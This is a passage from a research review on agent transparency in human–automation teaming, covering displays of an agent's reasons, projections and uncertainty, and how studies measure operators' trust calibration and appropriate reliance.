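| Steps | Plan; reasons; uncertainty | Plan with reasons; projections; uncertainty |
| Best decisions | Fullest display | Fullest display |
| Response time | No difference | Longer with the fullest display |
| Workload | No difference | No difference |
| Usability | Higher with reasons, then level | Highest with projections, lowest with uncertainty |
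| Trust in the agent's analysis | No difference | Highest with the fullest display |
| Trust in its recommendations | Highest with the fullest display | Highest with projections |

The 2020 paper's abstract describes the steps differently, as basic information, then reasons, then uncertainty. If both descriptions refer to the same experiment, one of them is wrong. If the plainest display already gave reasons, the improvement came from projections, uncertainty or both. Otherwise, the reasons alone might explain it.

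The two experiments compared the display with uncertainty against different alternatives, which may explain why its usability ratings were high in Mercado's experiment and the lowest in the follow-up. In Mercado's experiment, it scored higher than a display without reasons and about the same as one with reasons. In the follow-up, it scored lower than two displays with reasons. Both sets of results fit the explanation that people like to see the agent's reasons, and that adding uncertainty makes the interface no more pleasant to use and sometimes less so.

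The wording may also have mattered. Mercado's display gave short warnings, such as one about the effect of fog on speed. The follow-up's display showed what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead, for example that a search would find a missing man quickly. This gives the operator a specific assumption to check, but it takes longer to read and makes it clearer that the agent is guessing.

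*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an early evaluation of an interface based on the SAT model, describes the same trade-off. Usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance rose. A designer who went by usability ratings would have removed the uncertainty information. It is unclear how much this would have reduced performance, because the significant improvement in the follow-up was between the plainest and fullest displays, and the projections may have produced most of it.

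### When one more item removes the benefit

Extra information did more harm in a series of experiments on a convoy of vehicles in a simulated town. In each scenario, an agent called RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of them wrong. Participants also had to watch for threats and answer messages from their commanders, so they had plenty of reason to accept the advice without checking it.

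The advice came in three versions. One only recommended changing route. Another added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the third also gave the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour. In the first of two experiments, participants had information about their original route but none about the proposed one.

Participants who saw the reason for each recommendation accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit. Rejections of correct recommendations did not differ between the versions.

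Bhaskara takes this to mean that too much information can make operators complacent. But the third version added only a few characters to a one-line message, so overload seems unlikely. Ambiguity is a more plausible explanation, because an hour-old report of fog could be recent enough to act on, or the fog could have cleared. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, also attribute the return of complacency to ambiguous information. A clearer version of the same information, such as "fog in this area usually clears within an hour", might have helped.

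A designer who relied on the ratings in this experiment would have chosen the wrong version. Participants who saw only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but they gave the interface the lowest usability scores and RoboLeader the lowest trust scores. They trusted RoboLeader significantly less than participants who also saw the report's age, and only slightly less than participants who saw no reason. Higher trust was not an improvement here, because the groups with higher trust accepted more of RoboLeader's mistakes.

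*Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that overall NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ between the versions, but physiological measures were inconsistent with those scores. The overall scores also averaged out differences that appeared in the separate subscales. People were most satisfied with their performance when they saw only the reason, and they reported greater effort when they saw the ambiguous information.

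In the second convoy experiment, participants could see information about both routes, and showing the agent's reasons no longer helped much. The effect of showing reasons depended on how prone to complacency people had said they were. People who reported high and low tendencies behaved alike when the agent gave no reasons, but when it did, the low group did better than the high group, mainly because the high group got worse. Perhaps people who disliked checking used a plausible reason as an excuse not to, even though they now had the information they needed to check.

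The difference between the two experiments suggests that disclosure helps most when it gives operators information they cannot find elsewhere. In the first experiment, the agent's message was one of the few clues to whether a change of route made sense, while in the second, operators could compare the routes themselves.

An earlier pair of experiments by the same group offers weaker evidence of harm. Participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and tried to save resources. In the second experiment, which added a robot to the team, people who saw projected resource use spent more fuel than those who saw only the reasons, but less than those with the plainest display. Battery use did not differ, and the first experiment found no difference in resource use. With several measures and comparisons, one unfavourable result could easily be due to chance.

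### A robot that carries supplies

Selkowitz and colleagues tested situation awareness directly, using a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant monitored the robot with four displays. The first showed its status and current goal. The second added the main motive for its actions, such as saving time. The third also showed the predicted effect on its resources, and the fourth added uncertainty. When the robot met an obstacle, participants answered SAGAT-style questions about its status, reasoning and future state.

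Scores on questions about status did not differ between displays. With the third display, participants understood the robot's reasoning better than with the second, and predicted its future state better than with the first or second. These effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% to 7% of the variation in scores. Trust was also highest with the third display, and the choice of display accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust.

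The fourth display did not improve situation awareness further. Scores with it were not significantly lower than with the third display, nor significantly higher than with the plainer ones. This is weak evidence that showing uncertainty gave no extra benefit, and it does not suggest harm, though Bhaskara counts the lack of improvement as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people.

The second display added the robot's motives, but people understood the robot's reasoning no better with it than with the first. Their understanding improved only when the display also showed the predicted consequences. This does not fit a model in which each level of information supports the matching level of awareness. Participants may have inferred the reasons from the consequences, since a robot that is about to lose time on a detour must have some other reason for taking it.

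*The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), an earlier experiment with an autonomous robot in simulated towns, found that additional information did not improve situation awareness. The trust result has more support, because *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also found that adding uncertainty to the interface did not raise trust further.

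One experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review is an even clearer case of extra text that gave operators no new information. A robot's messages already stated that it saw an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. The longer messages added that it was turning to avoid a collision, which participants had presumably guessed. Their situation awareness and performance did not change, but their workload ratings rose, mostly on the physical demand subscale. The researchers thought that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

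### Nuclear operators and ship's navigators

Most of these participants were students or other members of the public, who had learned the task that day. Professionals might gain less from the extra information because they already know much of it, or they might gain more because they know how to use it.

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a whole control room. The first two of their three experiments used automation that controlled individual components. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the relevant component and gave details on extra screens. In the second experiment, the automation also announced its actions aloud.

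The operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations from normal, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their SART scores rose only in the second experiment, when the announcements included the cause of a failure.

In the third experiment, a single agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators monitored it and stepped in when necessary. Two additional displays showed the agent's current place in the sequence, what it had already done and what it would do next. Operators without these displays had to infer all this from the plant's instruments. Even so, the displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload or goals completed, and operators who had them noticed fewer deviations and checked less information.

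The type of agent may not explain why transparency worked for simple automation but not for an agent that runs a whole plant, because the position of the information also changed. In the first two experiments, much of it appeared where operators were already looking. In the third, it was on separate screens, so operators could not watch the agent and the plant at the same time. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these screens drew attention away from the process.

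A further experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the plant-wide agent's activities on the main plant displays and the component automation's activities only on separate ones. If location is the problem, the first combination should work and the second should fail. The result would matter because a separate panel is usually the cheapest way to add information about an agent to an existing control room.

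Navigators also benefited from seeing more, though it took them more time. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of a system that steers ships clear of collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of information about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs. The display drew on work with other navigators. The thesis that contains the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observations and interviews with 11 of them and design workshops with five.

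Displays that showed more information improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally made everything harder, but navigators with enough information about the system understood its reasoning about as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. This is more useful than an average gain because misunderstanding the system is most likely to cause an accident in complex traffic.

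However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. A few extra seconds could matter a great deal in a crowded strait, though they matter little when two ships are twenty minutes apart. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn designers to take care with time-critical uses.

Decisions were also slower and workload unchanged in the follow-up to Mercado's experiment. This may be because people who can take as long as they like deal with extra information by slowing down, so the work takes longer but doesn't feel harder. Under a strict time limit, they would have to read faster or skip some of the information, and the same display might then raise workload or lead to more mistakes. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that researchers still needed to test disclosure under time pressure.

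### Recent experiments on automated advice

Tatasciore and colleagues partly avoided the problem that comes from adding information in steps. They showed confidence labels with both the plain and the full display, so they could separate the labels' effect from that of the other information. The full display made people's use of the advice more accurate, but the labels did not.

Their fuller display still added reasons and projections together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The display could also have helped by telling people more about the vehicles and the weather, without telling them much about the program. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* examines whether transparency is equally useful when the program gives no recommendation. If people improve just as much without one, the information about the task is probably what helps them.

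*Adaptable Automation Transparency* bases its plans on an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations in the same laboratory's earlier studies, which gives some idea of the typical size of these effects. If individual gains follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about two thirds of people do better with the fuller display and a third do worse. That is a good reason to investigate whether operators should choose how much to see, as the study does over 150 missions. But people may not know which display is better for them. The convoy participants who made the fewest mistakes also gave their version the lowest usability ratings.

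Disclosure can also happen before the task begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simplified task in which people tried to keep ships from colliding. Some participants learned from the instructions which features of the situation an imperfect decision aid used. They followed its advice more often and performed better. This supports Lyons's view that transparency can come from training. An explanation in the instructions also takes up no screen space and no time during the task.

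Following advice more often can improve performance even if people are no better at spotting mistakes, so researchers need separate results for good and bad advice. They can also record how often people check the advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) included this measure in an experiment that varied how much was at stake.

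The effect of disclosure also depends on how the agent fails. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which all three factors affected how people used the automation. An experiment in which the agent makes only one type of error therefore cannot show that a display will help with other types. In Mercado's experiment, for example, the agent always failed because it lacked some information, and a list of reasons is best at revealing that kind of mistake. Reasons would probably help less if the agent had the right information but weighed it badly.

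With language models, it is harder to change what the display shows while keeping the agent the same. Asking a model to explain itself before it recommends a plan may change the plan, and the experiment then compares two agents as well as two displays. The researcher can avoid this by generating the recommendation and its reasons once, saving both, and hiding the reasons from half of the participants. Even then, the stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation, in which case the experiment measures the effect of showing plausible text rather than the model's actual reasons.

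Studies of how people work with language models often have a different aim. Chanda and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, for instance, measures the combined effect of a model's answer and its sources. Measuring what the sources added would require another group of physicians to see the same answers without them.

### What the reviews conclude

Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments that measured situation awareness, workload or performance in safety-critical work. Twelve used people who were not experts in the work, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176. They grouped the experiments by what the operator had to do:

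| Operator's job | Experiments | Effect of fuller displays |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | More correct decisions, no extra workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, and often lower workload |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | No clear pattern |

This grouping makes sense, because operators who only monitor an agent have no decision that the extra information could improve. But the evidence within each group is thin. Only five experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together. Some papers also reported too few statistics, so Van de Merwe and colleagues compared the directions of the results and not their sizes, which means a small experiment with an uncertain result counts as much as a large one.

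Two meta-analyses have produced different results. Researchers cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues to support the view that fuller displays can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

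These findings are less contradictory than they sound. Failing to show an average improvement is different from showing that there is none, and inconsistent studies make an average hard to estimate. If k studies are equally precise, the standard error of their average is

standard error = √[(v + τ²) / k]

Here v is the variance due to chance within each study, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Suppose ten studies have an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations and v is 0.04. If the true effects are similar (τ = 0.1), the standard error is 0.07 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44, so the studies show an improvement. If the true effects vary widely (τ = 0.6), the standard error is 0.2 and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. That interval includes zero, so the studies don't show an improvement.

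Rajabiyazdi thinks the true effects vary. In the abstract of a talk for TorCHI, a human-computer interaction group, she wrote that different ways of implementing transparency had led to contradictory results even in similar contexts. She saw little evidence that transparency was a generalisable principle. The convoy experiments support her view, because adding one fact to a message and then adding a second had opposite effects.

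Rajabiyazdi also ran her own experiment with a machine-learning system that helps people decide when equipment needs maintenance. She found no evidence that showing the reasons for the system's output improved how people used it, but she had only 24 participants. Even if each had used both displays, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations would have reached statistical significance only about half the time, so her result is compatible with the benefits other researchers have found.

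Reviews can also differ because they include different studies. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out technical reports, such as the 2017 account of the convoy experiments. Unfavourable and inconclusive results are probably more common in reports and theses than in journals, so a review limited to peer-reviewed papers may make disclosure look better than it is. Reviews that go beyond safety-critical work will include tasks such as judging loan applications, where people have more time and less to monitor.

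Whether a fuller display appears to help also depends on the outcome measured. If the display improves accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations and slows decisions by the same amount, a meta-analysis of accuracy will show a benefit, while one that averages accuracy and speed into "performance" will show no effect. This could easily happen with results like those of the follow-up to Mercado's experiment, where people made better but slower decisions.

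Reviewers also have to choose which disclosure levels to compare. In the first convoy experiment, the message that gave a reason had a clear benefit over the plainest message, but the fullest message had almost none. Reviewers who always compare the plainest and fullest displays will therefore tend to conclude that disclosure does little, when the problem may be one badly chosen item in the fullest display.

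An average over all these tasks and displays is of limited use to a designer. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that showing an agent's reasons helps people choose between its proposals when they know something the agent does not. Even that evidence comes largely from students who planned missions for simulated vehicles and had time to read. A team that wants to add information to a ship's bridge or a control room would learn more by testing each item with its own operators, including during failures and under realistic time limits.

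## Relating the factors to trust

Roundtree and colleagues left trust out of their drone study, so their results cannot show how closely trust is linked to explainability, usability and performance.

The definition of trust that researchers in this field cite most often comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes it as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting a plan or leaving the autopilot on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that people can have one without the other. An operator with no time to draw up a route may follow a planner they distrust, and an operator who trusts the planner may reject a plan because they know a bridge has closed. Lee and See add that reliance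 is often a matter of degree. One crew may check the autopilot every minute and another every hour.

Calibration is the match between the operator's trust or reliance and what the agent can do. If a planner produces six good plans out of ten, an operator who expects nine trusts it too much, and one who expects three trusts it too little.

Matching the agent's average is not enough. Suppose that an agent choosing between two plans is right 75% of the time, and an operator accepts 75% of its recommendations, picked at random. The operator's accuracy is

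0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

which is worse than the 75% they would get by accepting everything. The operator's reliance matches the agent's reliability perfectly on average, but they accept bad advice as often as good.

### Why more trust is not always better

A transparent interface should make operators trust a poor planner less, because they can see more of its faults. Higher trust is therefore a good result only if the agent deserves it.

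In a hypothetical study, operators work with two planners, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Researchers ask them how many of each planner's next 100 plans will be right.

| | Answer for the good planner (truth: 90) | Answer for the poor planner (truth: 60) | Average answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 75 | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Persuasive display | 85 | 85 | 85 | 15 |
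| Informative display | 88 | 62 | 75 | 2 |

The persuasive display raises average trust by 10 points but makes trust no more accurate, while the informative display nearly eliminates the error in trust without changing the average. A researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the persuasive display had worked and the informative one had no effect.

To detect the difference, researchers need to test each display with agents of different quality, but many experiments on disclosure use only one agent. In Mercado's experiment, for example, the agent was equally reliable with every display. Operators trusted its recommendations more with the fullest display, but researchers cannot tell from this whether operators trusted the agent too little with the other displays or too much with the fullest one.

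The question about the next 100 plans measures only expected accuracy, which is narrower than trust, but its answers can be compared with the agent's actual accuracy on those plans. With a trust rating, there is no way to tell whether 5 out of 7 is too high for a planner that is right 60% of the time.

### How researchers measure trust

The best-known questionnaire is the trust scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

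Critics object that reversing the distrust ratings and averaging them with the trust ratings treats distrust as simply the opposite of trust. An operator may reasonably find a planner dependable in clear weather and be wary of it in fog. If they rate all seven favourable statements and all five distrust statements 6, each distrust rating becomes 2 after reversal, and their average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12 = 4.3. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout gets almost the same score.

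Some of the statements, such as those about deception and integrity, suit a person better than a route planner. Another is about familiarity with the system, which grows with practice whether or not the operator's trust does. The distrust statements also come first, which may influence how people answer the rest.

Researchers can instead ask for a single trust rating after every mission. Ratings of 70, 74, 77 and then 45 would show a sudden loss of trust that a questionnaire at the end might miss. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that an agent's first failure can be especially damaging. Researchers did not fully understand how trust builds and changes during use, according to *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), so repeated ratings are worth collecting. However, a rating of 45 does not show whether the operator has discovered a real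 weakness or overreacted to bad luck. Asking after every mission may also make people think about trust more than they would at work.

Measuring acceptance behaviour avoids the problems of self-report, but operators can agree with an agent without relying on it. If an operator and an agent are each right 80% of the time on a choice between two plans, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of missions even if the operator never looks at the advice. Operators who have no time to check advice may also accept it despite distrusting it.

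Physiological signals could track trust without interrupting the task. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) put infrared sensors on the heads of 38 students to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The students worked in pairs with a software agent to decide where to place crime-prevention resources on a map. The researchers found it feasible to predict whether someone would trust the agent from the signals recorded in the 15 seconds before the decision.

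Some of the brain regions involved also respond to mental demand, so a change in their activity may mean that the operator is working harder. A program trained to predict acceptance is also limited by how well acceptance measures trust. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the agent was trustworthy.

### Ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that take into account what the operator would have done alone. The operator first makes a decision without help, then sees the agent's advice and decides again. The ratios use only cases in which one of the two was right at first and the other wrong:

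relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the right answer / cases where the operator starts wrong and the agent is right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / cases where the operator starts right and the agent is wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and an operator who always sided with whoever was right would score 1 on both. Suppose researchers test two displays, each with 40 cases where the operator starts wrong and the agent is right, and 20 where the operator starts right and the agent is wrong.

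| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 30 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| RAIR | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Right answers kept | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Right advice missed | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 6 |
| Right final decisions | 38 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The displays tie on accuracy, so the better one depends on the cost of each error. If missing right advice costs *u* and following wrong advice costs *w*, the total costs are

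display A: 10*u* + 12*w*

display B: 16*u* + 6*w*

Display B does less harm whenever *w* is greater than *u*, as might be true of a planner whose bad routes can send a drone into a storm, while missing a good route only delays the search. If losing a drone is three times as harmful as a delay, display A causes 46 units of harm and display B causes 34. For a collision alarm, ignoring a real warning may be three times as harmful as turning for a false one. Display A then causes 42 units of harm and display B causes 54.

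Operators with display B are nevertheless better at telling good advice from bad. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent was right and 30% when it was wrong, a gap of 30 points. With display A, the rates were 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points. Operators with display A make as many right decisions because they switch more often and the agent is right in two thirds of these disagreements. If the agent were right in only half of them, the same rates would give 34.5 right decisions out of 60 with display A and 39 with display B.

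*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that reliance ratios describe how people use advice and that researchers must test separately whether people can still do the task well when the advice is bad.

The ratios also show whether the team does better than its members would alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it does. Let C be the number of cases where only the agent is right at first, and I the number where only the operator is. If operators keep every answer the agent agrees with, the team beats the agent when

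RSR × I > (1 − RAIR) × C

and beats the operator when

RAIR × C > (1 − RSR) × I

Schemmer and colleagues state only the first condition, which is enough when the agent is at least as accurate as the operator. In the example, neither display meets it (8 against 10 and 14 against 16). Always following the agent would have produced 40 right decisions instead of 38.

### What explanations did to the ratios

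Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. About half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time.

Highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR barely changed, at 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so the change in reliance would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

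Without highlights, people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and to right advice 29.6% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Highlights widened the gap between the two switching rates from 1.5 points to about 8, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the increase could easily be chance.

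People with higher trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They accepted more of the AI's corrections but also gave up more right answers for its wrong ones, as one would expect if trust mainly affects how willing people are to switch.

Measuring the ratios requires people to commit to an answer first, which may make them less willing to change it, and many real tasks leave no time for two decisions. The ratios also ignore cases where the operator and the agent make the same mistake.

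Other researchers count those cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used Schemmer's approach, and another ten used an older one that counts any wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance. If display A's operators had also made ten of the same mistakes as the agent and left them uncorrected, the over-reliance rate would be 73% (22 out of 30) by the older method and 60% (12 out of 20) by Schemmer's. Readers therefore cannot compare over-reliance rates between studies without checking which cases each study counts.

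### Trust in a squad's robot

In a US Army Research Laboratory study, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested three displays for a simulated robot that travels with a squad of soldiers. Each of the 45 students who took part monitored the robot with one display. The plainest showed its current condition, such as its battery level. The second added zones that could help or endanger the robot, such as areas of possible shelling. The third added its projected condition and marked uncertain zones. Participants filled in an eleven-item version of the Jian scale before and after the task:

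| Display | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Condition only | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Condition and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Condition, zones, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only with the second display. The changes in trust differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.045), but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was significant. On a second questionnaire, which asked what percentage of the time the robot would behave as desired, changes in trust did not differ significantly. With only 15 people per display, the rise could be due to chance, and Boyce and colleagues consider the study better suited as a pilot.

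According to the abstract, the displays did not differ significantly on the situation awareness questions. However, the full results show a significant overall effect (p = 0.014) across four questions that every group could answer. The averages were close (78%, 78% and 76%), and no follow-up comparison was significant.

That comparison left out the questions about hazards because people with the plainest display could not have known the answers. On one of these questions, which asked why the robot's resources had fallen, participants scored 31% with the plainest display, 86% with the second and 79% with the third. Leaving the question out of a comparison of general awareness was fair, but it tested the information that the zones added. The study is therefore weak evidence that trust rose without any gain in understanding.

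The higher trust score (60.7 compared with 52.7) is not evidence of better calibration. The robot followed a fixed path and was equally capable in all three groups. Participants only watched it and answered questions, with no advice to accept or reject, so the study cannot establish which score was more appropriate.

### Trust from a good record and trust from disclosure

The effects of trust may depend on where it comes from. In a 2020 experiment by Hussein and colleagues, 32 people worked with a simulated drone swarm whose reliability and transparency varied. According to Eloy and colleagues, trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency led them to reject more wrong recommendations.

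Both kinds of trust went with high reliance and faster responses. They differed more clearly in rejections, as people whose trust came from reliability rejected a smaller share of wrong recommendations than people whose trust came from transparency.

A plausible explanation is that operators infer from a good record that they can usually skip checking, while disclosure helps them check. But these are correlations from a small group. People who are good at reading displays might both trust a transparent swarm more and catch more of its mistakes, without the trust itself helping.

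It is also unclear how much reliability increases reliance by increasing trust. In theory, people trust a more reliable agent more and therefore rely on it more. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, note that some experiments support this account and others contradict it. Operators might accept the swarm's advice because they notice that doing so leads to good results, regardless of how much they say they trust it.

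### How each factor can raise trust

A persuasive explanation can raise trust because people take it as a sign of competence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people believed long, plausible written explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people also check an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. An operator who already favours Plan A may therefore accept a poor reason for it, and then trust the planner more because its reasoning seems to match their own.

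Faithful explanations can have this effect too. If a planner correctly reports that it chose the fastest route, the clear and accurate explanation may impress an operator who has not noticed that the route crosses a minefield. To test whether explanations improve calibration, researchers should include wrong recommendations with clear, faithful explanations and check whether trust in those recommendations falls.

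When an interface is easy to use, people may wrongly conclude that the agent behind it is good too. In the squad robot study, trust rose with the display that also scored highest on usability (78.4, compared with 66.5 and 70.4 for the others). The difference in usability was not significant, and participants may have rated both trust and usability higher because they liked the display in general. Likewise, a crew that preferred the ship's display without the line about the position source might also trust the autopilot more, even though they could no longer see when the satellite signal had failed.

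Visible success is better grounds for trust because it is evidence of what the agent can do, but people can easily infer too much from it. If an agent succeeds *n* times in a row, failure rates of up to about 3/*n* remain plausible at the 95% level. So after fifty successful voyages, the failure rate could still plausibly be about 6%, even if later voyages resemble the first fifty.

Romeo and Conti note that success can also make people less critical of a system. And when an operator quietly corrects the agent's mistakes, observers may credit the agent for the team's good record.

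High scores on all three factors give researchers good reason to expect high trust, but not to expect that trust to be well calibrated. To judge calibration, they need to know how good the agent is and whether people respond differently to its strengths and weaknesses.

### Recent evidence that trust and reliance come apart

Recent reviews mostly agree that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behavior. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. They included only studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these 22 studies, 20 used participants without relevant expertise, so professionals may behave differently.

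*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants' trust ratings fell, but their reliance fell less, and they still relied on the AI too much. A designer who saw only the ratings might have concluded that this overreliance had stopped. None of the six studies formally tested calibration, for instance by checking whether recommendations that people thought 80% likely to be right were right about 80% of the time.

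In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the AI's explanations reported higher reliance, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance. If careful operators should check the evidence, a display that encourages them to do so could lower reliance ratings while improving decisions.

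*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why even a measure of appropriate reliance needs to be split by whether the advice was right or wrong. Adding written explanations raised the measure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The gain could come from greater willingness to follow advice, which raises the measure when enough of the advice is right.

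*When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger improvements, with high transparency reducing calibration error by 42.5% across 24 million driving decisions. The study used 24,000 simulated operators rather than human participants, and the researchers programmed the rules by which the operators' trust changed.

Simulation can help work out what a theory of trust implies, but the simulated operators here could misread a display, ignore a warning or find a false explanation convincing only if the rules allowed it. Hani and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out emotion, motivation and social context, and call for experiments with people to validate it.

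Even within the simulation, better calibration improved decisions only slightly. Accuracy rose from 69.2% without transparency to 72.1% with the most transparency. The simulated AI was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time, an average of 73.3%, so operators would have done slightly better by accepting all its advice.

### Whether operators need trust first

Designers may reply that operators need some trust in an agent before they can learn its limits, because operators who reject it from the start never find out what it does well. Trust also matters, according to Lee and See, because it guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. For example, a ship's crew can't inspect every line of an autopilot's software before leaving port.

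An operator who gives up on an agent after five trials could easily misjudge its accuracy by a wide margin. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the standard error of an accuracy estimate from *n* trials is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), which is about 18 percentage points after five trials and about 6 after fifty.

Too little reliance can also be the bigger problem. People in Schemmer's experiment ignored most of the AI's corrections, and clinicians in several of the studies Campagner and colleagues analysed lost accuracy mainly by overruling an AI that was right. When an agent is much better than its operators, raising their trust may well improve decisions. To do this, *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, in the hope that people will reject good advice less often without as large an increase in how often they accept bad advice.

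Operators can often gain experience of an agent without trusting it first. For example, a planner can run alongside them for fifty missions while they make their own decisions, and they can then compare its plans with the results to see its successes and failures. Designers would not need to make the planner look more convincing than it is.

This is harder with an autopilot, because a crew learns little about how it steers until they use it. They could start in open water, where they have time to take over, and practise with simulated signal failures before using it in a crowded strait.
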